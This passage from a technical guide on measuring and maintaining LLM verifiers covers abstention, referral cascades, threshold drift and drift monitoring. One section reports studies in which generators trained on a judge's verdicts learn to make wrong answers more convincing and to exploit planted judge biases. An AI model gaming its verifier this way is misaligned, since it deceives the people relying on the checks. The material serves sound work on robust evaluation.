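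These figures imply that the checker abstained on about 17% of the fabricated references and about 10% of the valid ones, so an abstention is a weak sign of fabrication. If a conference treated every abstention as a flag, the checker would miss under 1% of the fabricated references but wrongly flag about 15% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues leave out uncertain verdicts for the language models in the same comparison, so the checker's row follows a different rule from theirs. The models rarely abstained (coverage was at least 97%), so the difference matters mainly for the checker.

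An evaluation should count an abstention as whatever the system does with the case. If the system never publishes unresolved solutions, they count as rejections. If a person reviews them, the evaluation should report coverage (the share of cases the verifier decides), the false acceptance and false rejection rates on those cases, and the same two rates for the whole system after review, including the reviewer's mistakes. Two verifiers can be compared only at the same coverage or after the same kind of review.

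### When referral helps and when it does harm

Kim and colleagues also combined their checker with the language model GPT-5.1 in three ways, and the results depended heavily on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Fabricated references caught | Valid references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges every reference and may call the checker | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| The model judges every reference and always sees the checker's output | 84.3% | 14.4% |
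| The checker decides, and the model judges only the uncertain references | 97.4% | 3.9% |

Of the three arrangements, sending the model only the references the checker was uncertain about worked best by far. The other two let the model overrule the checker's good verdicts. The figures are probably optimistic, because the team developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a case where a second opinion made results worse. In their disaster-response tasks, a model plans a workflow, such as mapping a flood and then assessing the damage, by choosing among 26 tools and connecting the output of one to the input of another. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, produced many workflows for each of 183 tasks, and the system submitted the most common one. In each of the nine main sets of workflows, there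 were 18 to 34 tasks where a correct workflow was available but lost this plurality vote (which the study calls majority voting).

Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, used as a verifier, could correct wrong votes. It received the task, the tool specifications and the three most common workflows, without their vote counts, and chose one. In the 181 cases where the vote was wrong but a correct workflow was among the top three, it chose correctly 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for a random choice, so it had some ability to recognise correct workflows. But in deployment, the wrong votes aren't identified in advance. When they applied the verifier to all 1,105 cases with at least two different valid workflows, it corrected 90 wrong choices but replaced 175 correct ones with wrong ones. Results got worse in eight of the nine sets.

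They then let the verifier overrule the vote only when the two most common workflows had similar support. This removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain. The best limit on the margin, chosen with the answers known, gained four cases out of 1,647, which is well within chance variation. When they used other runs to choose the limit, there was a net loss of one case.

Low margins failed to identify the repairable cases partly because wrong workflows often won by wide margins. When GPT-4o-mini sampled its workflows independently, wrong winners received an average of 68% of the votes. On one task, 25 of 32 samples made two independent steps depend on each other, although the correct workflow was also among the samples. The verifier was also biased toward workflows with more steps. When it replaced a correct workflow with a wrong one, the replacement had more steps in 52.6% of cases,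 compared with 27.8% when it replaced a wrong workflow with a correct one.

Whether a second judge helps depends on three quantities, all measured on the referred cases. Let a be the share on which the original decision is right, r the chance that the second judge repairs a wrong decision, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Referral reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − a) × r > a × b

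If the original decision is right 80% of the time and the second judge corrects half of the errors, it must overturn fewer than one in eight of the right decisions to improve accuracy. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a stronger verifier might meet this condition on the same workflows. New evidence can also help, as the test results did in Shu's close panel votes.

The calibration in *Trust or Escalate* guards against this failure, because each later judge has to meet the error limit on the cases that earlier judges declined. Without such a test, a second judge's good average accuracy can be misleading, because the referred cases are harder than average. In the example, 216 of the 284 referred solutions are flawed, so rejecting them all without review is right 76% of the time. If both errors are equally bad, a second judge is worth calling only if it is right on more than 76% of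 these solutions.

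## When a chosen threshold stops working

A threshold is chosen using one verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates on one generator's solutions to one mix of problems. If the generator or the problems change, both rates can change, even if the verifier and the threshold stay the same.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

The most systematic measurements come from *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models) as both generators and verifiers. The 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the generators. Every verifier then judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible.

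Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions when the problems were easier. Gupta and Joshi quote false rejection rates from this study of 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. At those rates, a system would reject 5.4% of correct solutions if 90% of them came from easy problems and 10% from hard ones, and 24.8% if the split were even.

One likely cause is that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. In one hard problem, two people each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. A random ball is moved from the first bag to the second, and then a random ball is moved back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter generator found this answer, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, got 1/5 and rejected it.

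Generator strength mainly affects false acceptance. Stronger generators fail mostly on harder problems, so Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers already accepted most correct solutions, so that rate had much less room to change.

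Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, and a verifier can notice the contradictions. One problem was to find the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed a case where the sum is odd, then counted it as even and answered 100%. GPT-4o overlooked that two 2s also make an even sum, but its argument was otherwise consistent. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected Llama's solution and accepted GPT-4o's, even though it had worked out the right answer, 13/18, while rejecting Llama's.

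Two Qwen3 models that reason at length showed the same patterns, with a smaller rise in false acceptance. For 2026 models the evidence is more scattered, but it points the same way:

- In the citation tests of Kim and colleagues, two language models caught 72% to 73% of the fabricated references that GPT-5.1 had written, compared with 87% to 94% of those produced by altering references. GPT-5.1 caught only 66% of its own. There were just 90 references of its making, so these figures are rough.
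- Jin and colleagues had each of their six vision-language models judge the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden. The models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after an adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each generator's errors were.
- The checking programs that Yin and colleagues collected from 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted on average 79.2% of valid solutions to tool-call tasks but only 40.2% of valid solutions to code tasks. These are programs and not prompted verdicts, but they show how far a change in the task mix alone can move false rejection.

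### Resetting the threshold for each generator

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports the same effect of generator strength for ordinary program tests. The verifier was the original test suite of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and a much larger suite determined which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, the false acceptance rate rose with generator ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to raise, so the only way to reduce false acceptance is to improve the tests.

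Verifiers that output a score behave differently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 reward models to score answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to the competition problems of MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When the threshold was set separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. So the reward models had mostly given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong, and had not become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

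Suppose a new generator writes more polished solutions, and every solution in the example data gets one more accept vote than before, up to the maximum of five. Alternatively, suppose only the incorrect solutions gain a vote. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Accept votes needed | Old generator | All solutions gain a vote | Only incorrect ones gain a vote |
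|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% / 40% | 12% / 22% | 12% / 40% |
| 4 | 12% / 22% | 20% / 12% | 20% / 22% |
| 3 | 20% / 12% | 32% / 6% | 32% / 12% |
| 2 | 32% / 6% | 55% / 2% | 55% / 6% |
| 1 | 55% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% |

If all solutions gain a vote, the three-vote rule accepts 32% of the incorrect ones, but moving to four votes restores the old error rates exactly. The error rates of the old five-vote rule can't be recovered, because a six-vote threshold is impossible. A score with more levels would avoid this loss. If only the incorrect solutions gain a vote, the verifier has become worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, and no threshold restores the old combination of error rates.

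The reward models resembled the middle case, but that result covers only one pair of related generators on one benchmark. The study reports no such test for prompted judges, although those with a vote share or a P(Yes) also have a threshold to reset. The results of Zhou and colleagues can't show which case these judges resemble. Acceptance of correct solutions rose a little with stronger generators, as it would if all scores rose together, but it was already too close to 100% to rise much.

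To reset the threshold so that it accepts a fixed share of correct solutions, you need only solutions labelled as correct. With 100 of them, the actual acceptance rate should be within about 6 percentage points of a 90% target. Estimating the false acceptance rate at the new threshold still requires labelled incorrect solutions.

A stronger generator also raises the base rate, which can hide an increase in false acceptance. If the example's base rate rises from 20% to 60% while false acceptance under the three-vote rule doubles to 40%, precision still climbs from 52% to 77%. Users see better work among the accepted outputs, but the verifier now adds only 17 points to the generator's own accuracy, compared with 32 before, and may no longer be worth running.

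### New versions and prompts

Replacing the verifier while keeping the threshold is just as risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of several models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The two GPT versions disagreed at the cut-off on 33% of the proposals, and recalibrating on 48 reference proposals reduced this to 19%.

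Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a failure that an average score would not reveal. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The model's scores worked normally on code reviews.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set before a new version goes into use:

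| What has happened | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scores have collapsed | Over half of the items get one score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use the new version |
| The order has changed | The two versions agree on the ranking less than repeated runs of either version do | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Only the level has changed | More than 10% of items move across the threshold | Recalibrate |

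They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers are conventions. They also studied proposals, whose quality is a matter of degree. For solutions with known labels, it is simpler to run the new version on the labelled set and choose the threshold again.

Changing the prompt can shift a verifier's error rates as much as changing the model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one alternative prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models. That alone is not evidence of better checking, because a verifier that rejects nearly every proof would also have a false acceptance rate close to zero.

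A verifier's results can change even when its users change nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested how models apply legal and insurance rules, found that several frontier-model results did not reproduce six weeks later with the same prompt and test program. A team that uses a verifier through a provider's interface therefore has a reason to test the verifier at regular intervals as well as after its own changes.

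Judges trained specifically to grade answers can also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. All of them did worse at picking the correct one of two answers when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining on newer answers helped, and judges trained that way lost little accuracy on the older ones.

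### When the generator trains against the verifier

A new generator may happen to make errors that are harder for the verifier to detect. Training a generator on the verifier's verdicts tends to push it towards such errors, because it rewards every false acceptance. Error rates measured before training then understate the later ones.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school problems and judge its own answers without a key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, checked against an answer key that was not used in training, stayed at about 20%.

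Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. These are the false acceptance rates from one of three training runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Accept only if judges from all three families accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

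In a control run that rewarded agreement with the answer key, the judge's overestimate stayed almost the same and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The harm therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from this kind of training in general.

The set-up overstates the problem for most uses. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training the judge's acceptance rate was only 8.6 percentage points above the true accuracy. That gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Even then, the trained model got the judge to accept 54% of its wrong answers.

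Zhou's remedy is to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. False acceptance was still 71.9% when the judge was only told to recompute the answer, but fell to 1.2% when it had to commit first. This works when the judge can solve the problem. If it can't, it will reject correct solutions that differ from its own wrong answer, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls. On hard problems, the remedy therefore probably replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

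Training doesn't always have this effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Gupta and Joshi also describe a weak judge of medical answers whose share of wrong decisions among newly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. The incomplete program tests described earlier did not pass a larger share of wrong code as training went on.

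Some judges also accept answers that have no content at all, and a model in training can learn to produce them.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) similarly argues that false acceptance must be measured on the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be very good at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

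### Why checking accepted work is not enough

After launch, most teams check only accepted solutions, because those are the ones that reach users, so they cannot find false rejections.

Under the example's three-vote rule, 176 correct and 160 incorrect solutions are accepted, and the other 664 are rejected. Even if a reviewer labels all 336 accepted solutions without a mistake, those labels don't determine the false rejection rate, which also depends on how many rejected solutions are correct. The rate is 12% (24/200) if 24 of them are correct and 56% (224/400) if 224 are. From the accepted solutions alone, the reviewer can tell only that the rate is between 0% and 79%.

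The reviewer can't calculate the false acceptance rate either, because it also depends on how many incorrect solutions the verifier rejected, and the accepted solutions are only enough to calculate precision. The false acceptance rate is 20% in the first case and 27% in the second.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the rejected solutions too. The sample must be fairly large because only 3.6% of the rejections in the example are wrong. If a reviewer labels 200 rejected solutions and finds 7 correct ones, the estimated false rejection rate is about 12%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 21%. If a sample of 50 contains no correct solutions, the false rejection rate could still be about 18%.

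Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more false rejections for the same number of labels. Only 108 of the 664 rejected solutions have two accept votes, but they include 12 of the 24 that were wrongly rejected. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a new kind of false rejection may appear there first.

### Signals that need no new labels

Monitoring the acceptance rate and the distribution of scores takes no extra work, but it can show only that something has changed, not what. The example verifier accepts 33.6% of solutions. If the generator improves and the base rate rises from 20% to 30%, the acceptance rate becomes 40.4%. If instead every solution gains a vote, it becomes 44.4%. The acceptance rate rises in both cases, although only the first change is an improvement.

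The acceptance rate can stay steady while precision falls, because changes in the base rate and the error rates can offset each other. If the base rate falls to 10% while false acceptance rises from 20% to 27.6%, the verifier still accepts 33.6% of solutions, but precision drops from 52% to 26%. The score distribution may show a change that the acceptance rate hides, such as fewer unanimous votes, but only labels can confirm the cause.

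A fixed set of labelled solutions helps to narrow down why a threshold has stopped working. Because the solutions and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the verifier's scores on them must come from the verifier. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixed such a set into a stream of new work and tracked the gap between the judge's scores and human scores.

Testing the gap again after every new score with an ordinary significance test is a mistake, since each test is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, this common practice raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total W that starts at 1. Each rescored item multiplies it by

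1 + λ × (original gap − current gap)

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a stake chosen before the item's score is known. W tends to grow if the judge has become stricter. A second total with the sign reversed grows if it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected value of each total stays at 1, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An alarm at 40 on either total therefore keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, however often anyone looks.

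The method detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. When the change came from a stricter judge prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. These judges scored the quality of responses, but the same calculation works for accept-or-reject verdicts.

The fixed set can't show how the verifier handles a new generator's errors, so fresh samples are still necessary. But replacing the old examples with fresh ones can also mislead. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study verifiers that check one requirement among several, where the audit only records whether the whole task succeeded. If q is the share of failed solutions that meet the verifier's own requirement, then

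area under the ROC curve = (1 − q) × area on its own failures + q × area on other failures

On grade-school problems, one verifier checked only whether the answer was in the required format. As training taught the generator that format, the share of failures that were wrong answers in the right format (q) rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the verifier's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.51. When only formatting failures were compared with correct answers, the area was still above 0.99. A perfect format checker would have fallen to about 0.52, because it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in the right format.

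Retraining the verifier on fresh outputs may make it worse, because those outputs contain almost no formatting failures. Cieślak and Łubiński found this problem in a study of heart recordings, where keeping examples of old failures in the training data prevented it. The audit set should also include old failures and label each requirement separately.

### A maintenance routine

1. **Store the evidence.** With every verdict, save the score, the individual votes, the model version and the prompt. Anyone can then evaluate another threshold without calling the verifier again.
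2. **Watch the acceptance rate and the scores** for each type of task separately, since a change in one type can disappear in the total. Treat a shift as a reason to label more solutions, not as a reason to move the threshold.
3. **Rescore a fixed labelled set at regular intervals.** Include old kinds of failure that the current generator rarely produces. Keep the set out of the generator's and the verifier's training data.
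4. **Label random samples of both accepted and rejected work.** Estimate both error rates and the base rate, weighting each label by how heavily its group was sampled.
5. **Measure again after any change** of generator, verifier version, prompt or task mix, before the old threshold decides any cases. Further training of the generator counts as a change of generator. Calibration and abstention limits need the same treatment, since a map fitted on other material can make probabilities worse.
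6. **Choose the new threshold on one part of the new labels and test it on the rest.** If no threshold meets the old limits, the verifier needs a better prompt, a stronger model or additional evidence.

When labels are scarce, labeling should start with the new generator's solutions, because they reveal changes that rescoring old solutions would miss. Until enough of these are labeled, a person can review the cases near the threshold and a random sample of the rest.
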